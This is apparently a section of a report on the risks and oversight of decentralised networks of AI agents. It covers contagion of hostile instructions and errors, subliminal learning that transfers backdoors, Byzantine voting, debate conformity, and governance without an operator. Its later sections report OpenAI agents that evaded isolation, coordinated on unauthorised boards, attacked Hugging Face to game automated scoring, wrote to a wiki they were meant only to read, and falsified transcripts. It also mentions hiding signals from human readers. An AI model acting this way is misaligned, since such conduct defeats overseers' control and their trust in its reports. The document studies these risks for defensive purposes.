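Wu and colleagues suggest that an outbreak can also begin by accident, when one agent breaks a rule to finish a difficult task and other agents find its work and continue it because it looks like an established plan. To test whether agents would continue such work, Wu and colleagues gave them half-finished tasks whose earlier steps were already leading towards a prohibited action, and told them to continue. Across 20 scenarios, agents carried out prohibited actions in 40–95% of cases, depending on which of four model set-ups was used, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. The rates were also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when Wu and colleagues asked directly for the same harm.

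Agents that rarely start something harmful may therefore often continue it. However, the experiment presented the hostile steps as the agent's own earlier work, and a message from a peer would probably influence the agent less. Wu and colleagues tested only this one stage and did not observe harmful behavior spreading through a chain of agents.

A real attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents prompted the study by Wu and colleagues. METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, investigated it and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wu and colleagues can't say whether the agents told one another about the board or found it independently, so it is unclear how much of the incident was contagion.

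Honest errors can spread even more easily. Suppose E misreads a law and tells A that the notice period is three months instead of two. A posts this on the board, and C's agent includes it in a summary. D's agent reads both posts and treats them as two independent sources. A filter for hostile instructions misses the error because the messages contain no such instructions. The simple model keeps p constant, but p may rise as the error spreads because each repetition makes it look better supported.

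A similar cascade occurred in Wang and Saxena's market simulation without an attacker or a false headline. Adding 400 agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The agents reacted to real prices, but their own sales were pushing those prices down. Every trader sees the same price, which links market participants more tightly than a notice board does, so the size of the effect wouldn't carry over to nodes that exchange facts about leases.

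If posts link to their signed originals, D's agent can trace both to E and count them as one. A correction to an error also has to reach every node that saved it, which is much easier if nodes record where they sent the error.

### Traits passed on through training

An owner can delete hostile text or an error from an agent's memory, but training changes the model's weights. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a student model trains on a teacher model's text and picks up a trait that has no apparent connection with that text. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which researchers told the teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers then started naming owls as its favourite animal.

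Dubiński and colleagues tested more consequential traits. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%. Another teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on number sequences from this teacher answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the others. A third student, trained on numbers from a model that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model without this training.

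The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the tokens alone. Peers usually send each other only text. With only text, transferring the French backdoor took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French for at most 17% of prompts that included a woman's name. The letter-counting student did learn from text alone.

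The effect depends strongly on whether the two models share a base model, the starting point from which developers train different versions. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen teacher's answers, it counted 9.5% of letters correctly, against 9.3% for a comparison model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction. Shifting the student's activations the same way helps the student predict the teacher's text, so training strengthens that shift. A direction taken from one model fits another model's text less well. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a single shift reproduced the skills in *Beyond Owls* less fully than training did.

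A preference can pass between models that don't share a base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number sequences and counted how many developed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every comparison model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia models with different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Some preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, but the increases were small.

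Researchers disagree about which training methods allow subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to adapters of a certain size and found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, adjusted the training speed for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With much more data, training all the weights produced the effect too. Both groups observed it with adapters, which are what most people can train at home.

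The trait can also stay hidden. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 98% of replies with the standing instructions used in its training, and in about 1% with different ones. An owner who tested the model with different instructions would find nothing unusual.

Subliminal learning can't occur in a network that only answers requests, because no node's weights change. It can occur if nodes share a base model and train on one another's output. In *Sharing is Caring* (2025), for example, nodes exchange generated answers and use them for training. Software can check whether those answers are correct, but a correct answer can still pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. Subliminal learning could also occur in a network without built-in training, if a node's owner saved thousands of answers from a node with the same base model and trained an adapter on them. Using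 answers from a different base model reduces the risk more reliably than reading through the answers.

### Lowering R

Defences against hostile instructions work by lowering k or p.

| Defence | What it lowers | Example for node A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer contacts | k | The agent may message only B and C | Less cooperation |
| Lower susceptibility | p | A model that refuses more often, with permission limits outside it | Resistance varies by route and model |
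| No lasting memory of peer text | k, because A stays infected for less time | A sandbox that discards changes after each session | Text can spread during the session |
| Quarantine | k, once somebody notices | Peers stop accepting A's messages | Carriers may show no symptoms |

An outbreak dies out if R = kp is below 1, where k is the number of peers an infected agent contacts and p is the chance that each becomes infected. At Kimi K2.5's 40%, an infected agent could contact two peers and R would be 0.8. At MiniMax-M2.5's 84%, it could contact only one. Halving both k and p reduces R to a quarter, but with MiniMax-M2.5 and five contacts, R would fall from 4.2 to 1.05, which is still above the threshold. Fewer contacts also make the network less useful. Wu and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a study in which defences that slowed the spread of hostile instructions could also impair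 cooperation.

If some nodes are completely immune, for example because they run Zha and Wang's defence, their share must exceed 1 − 1/R to stop the spread. With five contacts, the threshold is 50% of nodes for Kimi K2.5 and 76% for MiniMax-M2.5. No central operator has to install the defence, since each immune node stops the text that reaches it. But the owners most likely to install it are probably also the most careful in other ways, so the most vulnerable nodes may be the last to get it.

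Quarantine depends on speed. In Zhang and colleagues' projection, the infection keeps growing as long as

(1 + kp)(1 − c) > 1

where k is the number of contacts per round and c is the share of infected agents that owners clean each round. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone can't contain the worm, because 37–58% of agents stay infected even with c = 0.5. Their formula does allow it at higher rates. With five contacts, owners would have to clean more than 67% of infected agents per round for Kimi K2.5 and more than 81% for MiniMax-M2.5. That would be hard to achieve when many carriers show no symptoms, and a clean agent can catch the same text again when it reconnects.

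The network has to decide what a quarantine covers, as well as who may order one. If B's agent turns out to be a carrier, A, C and D can block B's key until B's owner has restored the laptop from a clean copy. They also have to remove B's posts from the board and check any agent that has read them. If one of them has trained a model on B's answers, deleting the posts won't undo the training, so that node's owner has to go back to weights saved before it.

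## What agreement among peers is worth

If A, C and D vote on whether to block B's key, they can all reach the same decision and still be wrong about whether B's agent is a carrier. Consensus means that the honest nodes settle on the same value, whereas correctness means that the value is true. Consensus on a block list has some use of its own, because the list works only if everyone follows the same one. But consensus on the notice period in a lease has no use of its own, because if five nodes agree on three months and the statute requires two, A's owner still has the wrong number.

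### Byzantine agreement

A Byzantine node may behave in any way at all, including lying differently to different peers. The classical result, from work by Lamport, Shostak and Pease around 1980, is that n nodes can reach consensus despite f Byzantine nodes only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

If up to f of a network's n nodes may be Byzantine, a node has to decide after n − f replies, because the other f may never arrive. Any two groups of n − f nodes share at least n − 2f members. To stop the two groups from settling on different values, the shared members must include at least one honest node, so n − 2f has to be greater than f. The six nodes A to F can therefore tolerate one Byzantine node. If E and F have the same owner and both cheat, the network would need a seventh node.

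The bound applies when messages are unsigned, or when nobody knows how long a message may take to arrive. If nodes sign everything and every message arrives by a known deadline, an honest majority is enough, but home connections don't guarantee one. The bound also assumes that the list of members is fixed and that honest nodes can tell whether two values are the same. Sybil identities undermine the first assumption.

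Language models make that last condition hard to meet. B might answer "two months", C "eight weeks, or two months if you pay monthly", and D "2 months (section 14)". Software that compares the text finds three different values, so a person or a model has to judge whether the answers are equivalent. A model can make a mistake or be misled by something F wrote. If every node judges for itself, honest nodes may reach different conclusions about whether the answers match. A format that allows only a number of months avoids the problem, but most questions don't fit such a strict format.

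Some networks instead have a leader propose one exact text, on which the others vote. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that a run of hostile leaders can repeatedly delay the decision, and that a majority may accept a leader's mediocre answer when better ones exist. In their design, workers answer separately and a second group of nodes, the evaluators, scores every answer. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. When each evaluator gives an answer a single score, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give 16, 17 and 18 and two hostile ones give 0, the average falls to 10.2, but the median is still 16. The method protects against a hostile minority of evaluators, but not against a mistake that the honest ones share. Jo and Park's evaluators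 were mostly large commercial models, so their tests are weak evidence of how well peers with laptops would judge one another.

Models do poorly when they have to reach consensus by discussion. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number and asked the group to settle on one of them, with no reason to prefer any. In 600 runs without a hostile agent, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. For the better of the two models, Qwen3-14B, mentioning possible hostile agents in the prompt lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the groups did include hostile agents, they mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad value. Both models were small and from one family, and larger ones may do better. However, ordinary consensus software already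 reaches agreement by a fixed procedure, so a network has little reason to leave the task to models.

### Five votes

Suppose A asks five peers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a tenant may leave early, and takes the majority. If each peer is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

P = 10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

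The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways exactly three and exactly four of the peers can be right. The vote is right 83.7% of the time, which is clearly better than a single peer.

If one of the five always votes wrong, at least three of the four honest peers have to be right, and the chance of a correct majority falls to 65.2%. Five nodes can tolerate one Byzantine node, so consensus software would still ensure that every honest node records the same result, but that result would be right less often than one honest peer chosen at random. With two hostile peers, all three honest ones have to be right, which happens 34.3% of the time.

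Peers may also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time all the honest peers share one answer, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise they answer independently. If all five peers are honest, the majority is then right 76.8% of the time, so voting improves accuracy by half as much as it would if they always answered independently.

| Hostile peers among the five | Honest peers independent | Honest peers share an answer half the time |
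|---|---:|---:|
| None | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| One | 65.2% | 67.6% |
| Two | 34.3% | 52.2% |

With hostile peers, sharing helps because the honest peers then vote as a block and outnumber the others, but it can't raise the result above 70%. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions that most peers get wrong. If five honest, independent peers are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time.

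### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, so replacing weak peers with better ones can make the votes less independent. Models with unrelated names can also share errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

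A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of effective votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39 for a panel of nine models, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) got about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges checking product data. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families.

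Peer-to-peer networks probably have the same problem, since Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 dominated the exposed Ollama servers that SentinelLABS surveyed. If the correlations in *SynthAVE* are a rough guide, 100 nodes running models from one family are worth about 1.9 independent votes, barely more than the 1.8 from three nodes running models from three different families. Nodes running the same model would add even less.

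More peers can't fully compensate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that correlated errors leave a majority vote with a minimum error rate, however many models take part:

minimum error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r)

α is the accuracy of each model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof assumes that a hidden score decides whether each model errs, and r is the correlation between these scores, so it isn't the same number as ρ. With α = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the minimum is about 23%. Even an unlimited number of peers would then be right only 77% of the time.

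Test results are mixed on whether voting is still worthwhile. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which is closer to A's question than the other tests, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *SynthAVE*'s panel did better than each of its members, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of different models had a low enough error correlation for voting to work in practice. One likely reason for the difference is how much the members vary in quality, since weaker models can outvote a much better one. If A knows which peer has the best model for its question, it may do better to ask only that peer.

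### Fortytwo's peer ranking

In a network called Fortytwo, nodes compare the answers instead of counting them. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe the system they built, and all the results below are theirs. It works like this:

1. The network sends a question to nodes that specialise in its subject, and each node writes an answer.
2. If there are N answers, each node draws up to 3N random pairs of them, leaving out its own. The draw depends on the node's identifier and on a hash from a blockchain, so nobody can predict it but anyone can check it later.
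3. For each pair, the node writes a comparison of 50 to 100 tokens and picks the better answer.
4. The network turns all these choices into one score per answer, with more weight for nodes with a better reputation, and returns the answer with the highest score.
5. It then updates the reputations. A node gains if its answer won or if its choices matched the final ranking.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 to rank items from comparisons in pairs. Each answer i has a quality π_i, and the model assumes that a judge prefers i to j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). An answer of quality 3 should therefore beat one of quality 1 in 75% of comparisons. The network looks for the qualities that maximise

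ℓ(π) = Σ_a R_a Σ_(i,j) [y_ij log(π_i / (π_i + π_j)) + (1 − y_ij) log(π_j / (π_i + π_j))]

R_a is the reputation of node a, and the inner sum runs over the pairs that node a compared. y_ij is 1 if the node preferred i and 0 if it preferred j. If there are only two answers, this amounts to a weighted vote. Suppose three nodes with a reputation of 1 each prefer "two months" and two nodes with a reputation of 2 each prefer "three months". The total weights are 3 and 4, so "three months" wins.

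Larin and colleagues tested 35 nodes running three large open models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Peer ranking got 85.9% right, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among the same models. Reputation contributed little to this gain. In a separate comparison, removing the reputation weights lowered the full system's score from 84.9% to 83.2%, while removing the written comparisons lowered it to 79.6% and removing the variation in how randomly the models chose their tokens lowered it to 75.8%. Each final answer takes about 40 times the resources of asking one model. Grok 4 alone scored 87.7% on the same questions.

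Reputation in Fortytwo partly measures conformity. Nodes enter by answering qualifying questions, but after that their reputation depends on agreement with the group. About half of the nodes in the test ran the same model, GPT-OSS 120B. If that model misread a statute, those nodes would tend to confirm one another's mistake and gain reputation, while a node that preferred the right answer would lose some.

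The system's check for collusion could also penalise honest nodes. It reduces a node's weight if another node ranks it in the top half much more often than expected by chance. With the typical settings and 35 nodes, if B ranks C's answers in the top half 90% of the time, the formula cuts C's weight to about 6% of what it was, even if C's answers deserve that ranking.

The tests of the network under attack are weaker evidence than they first appear. Larin and colleagues report that "prompt injection" lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.2 for single models. But this test added irrelevant remarks to the question, such as a comment about a cat on the roof, and changed the letters of the answer options. It didn't include an answer that told the judges to rank it first. Every node that compared such an answer would read the instruction, and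 because the nodes ran only three different models, the same instruction might sway many of them.

In another test, some nodes submitted random or hostile rankings. Accuracy stayed above 70% when up to 30% of nodes did this. That share is below the classical limit of one third, although Larin and colleagues say the result exceeds the limit, which concerns consensus and not accuracy. If accuracy was only just above 70%, these nodes had removed most of the advantage over a simple vote.

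### Debate with a confident wrong peer

In a debate, models read one another's answers and then revise their own. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different providers judge whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of debate. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a usable verdict throughout, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority view the models had been shown. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented on two-thirds of the wrong decisions, but by the last round every wrong decision was unanimous.

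Conformity explains only part of the rise in unanimity. Asking the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts produced 79.6% of that rise. But when Shu showed them random verdicts, they tended to follow those too.

The debate also removed the chance to correct mistakes. Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the code's tests. This corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 cases before the debate and in none afterwards, because a single vote matters only when the others are almost evenly split.

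In other experiments, models changed their answers less often. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B, found that models kept their initial choice in 92–97% of comparisons. This is consistent with Shu's result, where only 11.8% of individual verdicts changed in the first round, because most panels were already close to unanimous and needed only a few changes to get there.

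How easily a model gives in to its peers depends on what is in its context. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B adopted that answer on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid its earlier answer. In all four models tested, the activations of some agents that gave in still contained the fact behind their original answer, so these agents had changed what they said without fully dropping that fact.

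Support from one other peer also matters. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work in which a single correct dissenter made models much less likely to yield. Longer arguments are less clearly useful. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) looked at 487 cases in which a model adopted a peer's answer only after reading the peer's full reasoning. The model went from wrong to right in 30% of these cases, from right to wrong in 34%, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest.

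The choice of peer can matter more than the debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B got 60.7% of difficult questions right when they debated one another and 66.7% when each reviewed its own work alone. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with gpt-oss-120b. In some runs, they told the new model to defend a wrong answer confidently.

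| Third member of the panel | Honest members' changes that ended in a wrong answer | Honest members' final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Another Llama | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues calculate how high the chance of a new peer being hostile has to be before adding it does more harm than good. Based on the middle column, the threshold is 98%, high enough to justify adding almost any stranger, but that column leaves out how often the models changed their answers. They changed them over three times as often with the hostile peer as with another Llama. Based on final accuracy, an honest peer adds 29 points and a hostile one subtracts 20, so the threshold is about 59%. Even that is probably too high, because the 71% seems to include the answers of gpt-oss-120b, which may simply be better at mathematics.

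Adding a different honest model also helped when a panel already had a hostile member. With one hostile Llama in a panel of three, the honest members lost 31% of the questions they had all answered correctly at first. Replacing one honest Llama with gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6%.

### Asking for a second opinion

A second opinion is most useful to A if it comes from a different model. A could ask B for an answer from Llama and C for one from Qwen, and count several nodes that use the same model family as one vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studied models that process images, finds that voting by family works better under certain conditions, including that the families differ in size and each is right more than half the time. Different sources may help even more. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* suggests giving agents different information or tools, though it didn't test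 this. For example, B could work from the statute and C from a guide by a tenants' association.

The peers should also answer before they see one another's answers. If A collects the answers itself over encrypted connections, it only has to keep them private until the last one arrives. If the peers collect them together, each can first publish a hash of its answer combined with a long random number, then reveal both once all the hashes are in. Without the random number, F could hash every plausible number of months and find the one that matches B's hash. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) combine this method with votes weighted by stake and claim correct results with up to 30% hostile participants. The method stops F from copying or countering B's answer, but E and F can still agree on a lie beforehand. For a second opinion, Mesh LLM instead puts a peer's text into the first model's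 context, so the result is no longer two separate answers.

Hiding which model wrote an answer may also help, though the evidence is limited. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had models score answers to 58 questions with and without the name of the model that wrote them. Some scores changed on political questions. On factual questions, only one of 18 pairings of judging and answering models showed a statistically significant change, which is about what chance would produce.

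Votes also need a limit per owner, and A shouldn't let peers set their own weight. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) warns against using the confidence that each agent reports, since a hostile agent can claim any value, and has the receiver calculate it instead. Suppose A's friends B, C and D are each right 70% of the time, independently, while two strangers, E and F, share an owner and always vote wrong. With five equal votes, the majority is right 34.3% of the time and wrong 65.7%. If E and F together get one vote, the majority is wrong only 21.6% of the time, and 44.1% of votes end in a tie, in which case A's owner can look the answer up. If A asks only its friends, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Leaving out E and F lowers accuracy by about five percentage points if they are honest and as good as the others, so for a question that A can't check, it is usually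 better to ask only friends.

If A can check the answers, it doesn't need a majority. Among five independent peers that are each right 70% of the time, at least one is right in 99.8% of cases. If four of the five are hostile, the remaining one is still right 70% of the time, and the others can't outvote it. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, while their majority was right only 84.3% of the time. A could ask each peer for the section number and the exact sentence that supports its answer, then use ordinary software to confirm that the sentence appears in the current statute. F could still quote a real section that doesn't apply to the lease, so A's owner has to read the section before relying on it.

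## Oversight when no one runs the network

A's owner can look up the statute before relying on E's answer, but can't see what E does for other people. Suppose F's owner gets a hundred workers to write scam letters to tenants. Each worker handles only its own share of the letters, and nobody sees them all. On a hosted service, every request would pass through one company's servers.

### What an operator can do

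According to SentinelLABS, the companies that host leading models have security and fraud teams, limit how fast customers can send requests, and have reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups used their models for spam, phishing and disinformation. A network without an operator can replace only some of these safeguards.

| Power | Hosted service | Network without an operator |
|---|---|---|
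| See patterns across users | The company can compare requests from all accounts | Workers can compare requests only by sharing information about them |
| Limit use | One quota covers each account | Each worker can set a quota, but the requester can go to the next worker |
| Withdraw a model | The company removes it from its servers | Every owner has to delete their own copy |
| Suspend an account | The company closes it | Each node can block a key, but its owner can create another |
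| Investigate | The company has the records and can question its staff | Many owners have the records and may delete them or refuse to answer |

A central operator's ability to see patterns across requests is the hardest part of oversight to replace. If F's owner wants 3,000 letters and sends 30 requests to each of 100 workers, a worker that receives 30 requests about unpaid rent may reasonably assume that they come from a letting agency. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) gives the example of price-fixing, which no single agent's behavior would reveal. Workers could compare hashes of their requests, but changing one word of a request changes its hash. Comparing requests by meaning would work better, but it would also reveal more about every honest requester.

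Quotas have a similar gap. If each of the 100 workers allows 50 requests per key per day, a user with one key can make 5,000 requests a day. A network-wide quota needs a shared count of each key's requests and some way to stop people from creating extra keys.

The software's developers have limited power to withdraw a model. McKelvey writes that Mesh LLM's code determines which versions of the program are compatible, so a new release could drop a model and refuse to connect to older versions. Only nodes whose owners install the update would drop the model, and because the program is open source, anyone could publish a version without the change.

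### The case for having no operator

Supporters of these networks see most of those powers as the problem. McKelvey calls relying on a hosted model "a surrender" of control over the model, the data and the hardware. Lin and Zhang add that a few providers set the prices, quotas and terms, which matters most to small teams and to schools and firms in regions with limited resources.

Privacy is also part of the case. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that a few companies dominate the market for rented computing power, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Governments could demand the data, and attackers could steal it.

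A network can also keep working when some of its members leave. Lin and Zhang calculate that if three home machines each offer a model 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one is available 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³). They caution that real failures are correlated, for example when a power cut hits three machines in one student residence. A company can go bankrupt or be ordered to close, but no single order reaches every owner in a network that spans many countries.

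Some supporters make a broader political argument. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) notes that governments can regulate computing power because it is easy to detect and a few suppliers control it. The paper expresses the hope that networks of smaller actors can get around this bottleneck. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) mention cheap, collectively owned models as a possible protection against economic and political disempowerment.

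Since individual peers can still read prompts and substitute models, the network's real advantage is that no single party can do either to everyone.

### The governance inversion

The main counterargument is what SentinelLABS calls "governance inversion." Regulation usually assumes that a few companies deploy a technology and draw on many suppliers. With open models, thousands of people deploy models supplied by a few developers. Responsibility is scattered among those people, and the developers they all depend on can't see what happens to the copies.

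Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes a popular 4-bit model ignore its instructions. The developer can publish a corrected model, but owners have to install it themselves and may never hear of the problem. SentinelLABS therefore recommends that developers keep monitoring models after release and plan how to coordinate a response to misuse.

A node in someone's home is also harder to act against. A cloud provider can switch off a misused machine, but a security team often has no contract with the owner of a home laptop and no legal authority over it. An attacker can also send traffic through that laptop, so that the traffic looks to a bank or website like an ordinary household's.

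Kryś and colleagues worry most about emergencies in which a model is out of control or someone is using it to cause severe harm. They argue that it may still be possible to shut down a model with open weights, because running a large model for many users takes expensive hardware that is mostly in data centres. A true peer-to-peer network could remove that option. As of 2025, they knew of no training network that had become fully decentralised.

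*Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews ways to govern the use of models, considers decentralised inference the hardest case for industry self-regulation. As a fallback, it suggests governing the chips. That may work for data-centre cards, but the networks described here run largely on laptops and gaming PCs that people already own.

Supporters and critics agree that nobody can switch such a network off, but they disagree about whom this protects. Supporters think mainly of users who need protection from companies and governments, while critics think of scammers and, at worst, a dangerous model. Which of these matters more depends partly on values.

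Part of the disagreement is factual, however, because it depends on how much the network adds to what its members could do anyway, which Kryś and colleagues call the marginal risk. A single laptop can write scam letters, so the network adds little there except speed. It adds more when people pool memory to run a model that none of them could run alone. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the leading models and defences keep up. There is little to dispute about a network of six friends with an invite token, because they all know whom to contact if there is a problem.

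### Coordination that nobody planned

The attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier grew out of tests in July 2026, in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, on cybersecurity tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked the site mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

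No person set up the board or put an agent in charge of it. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found it and posted over a thousand messages. One agent began handing out work and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

The investigation had limits. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no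 lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

Even so, the incident is good evidence that agents can organise on a large scale once they can leave one another messages, despite their developer's attempts to keep them apart. Redwood Research suggests that training may contribute. Agents that learn to work with helper agents also seem to look for other peers. This makes them more useful, but it also makes unauthorised coordination more likely.

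The incident can't show how often this would happen on a volunteer network. OpenAI's agents ran at the same time on a few capable models and faced the same scoring system, so a trick that worked for one could work for the others. Nodes on a volunteer network might be doing unrelated jobs, such as summarising a lease or planning a holiday, and many run small models without tools. The risk would be higher if many owners ran the same agent on the same job, for example to earn money in one market. Their agents wouldn't have to break out of isolation, because features such as Mesh LLM's notice board already let them exchange messages. Models may also be able to hide signals in text that looks ordinary to people, so people reading a public board might miss some of the coordination.

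A second case shows how much oversight depends on whether an operator discloses what it knows. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were doing timed research tasks and were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. Activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out about the posts, probably because the company intervened. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company then kept quiet about the posts for weeks.

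Outsiders could reconstruct the events because the wiki saves most of its edit history. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers later found more such sites. Outsiders still lacked the agents' internal reasoning, which only OpenAI had. In a volunteer network, by contrast, any member could publish the messages their node received, but nobody could stop all the agents within a day.

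According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models took part in such incidents, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether training had encouraged the behavior. A full investigation could take weeks or months. On a volunteer network, investigators might be able to answer all but the last of these questions from the owners' records. For the last, they would need training records from the model's developer, who may have no connection with the network.

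### Substitutes for an operator

Signed receipts can establish what two nodes agreed to do. In Lin and Zhang's market, the gateway assigns the jobs and signs each job's description before sending it out. When the job is done, the gateway and the worker both sign a receipt containing a hash of the output and the amount due. If the gateway refuses to sign, the worker can open a dispute using the job description and its own signed proof of completion. A and E could exchange similar receipts directly, and E's owner couldn't later deny that E's key had signed the answer.

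Receipts help when the two sides disagree, but not when they conspire, because they can agree not to create one. F can also sign with a key it never uses again. Receipts also reduce privacy, because they record who worked for whom and when. Lin and Zhang add a random number to the input before hashing it, so nobody can guess a short prompt from its hash.

An append-only public log stops people from changing receipts after they are recorded. Lin and Zhang take the idea from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Such a log hashes the receipts in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, and so on until a single hash, called the root, covers them all. To prove that a log of a million receipts contains a particular one, its operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20. Anyone can then recompute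 the root from the receipt and those hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

The log's operator could still show different versions to different people, so independent monitors have to compare roots. The log also can't include receipts that nobody submitted. Workers in a paid market have a reason to submit receipts, since they want to be paid, but volunteers don't.

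Lin and Zhang's log leaves out prompts and outputs, so an investigator couldn't find the scam letters in it. The investigator would see only that one key was used to buy 3,000 jobs, or that 100 keys were used to buy 30 each. The entries are also permanent, so anyone who later learns who owns a key can look up its whole history.

Local records can include the full text without collecting it in one place. If every owner saves their node's requests, replies and tool calls, an investigator can ask for the relevant ones after an incident. But an owner with something to hide can delete theirs. Publishing a hash of each day's records would expose later changes, though not entries that were false from the start. Agents can falsify records too. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. A separate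 program that the agent can't alter should therefore write the records.

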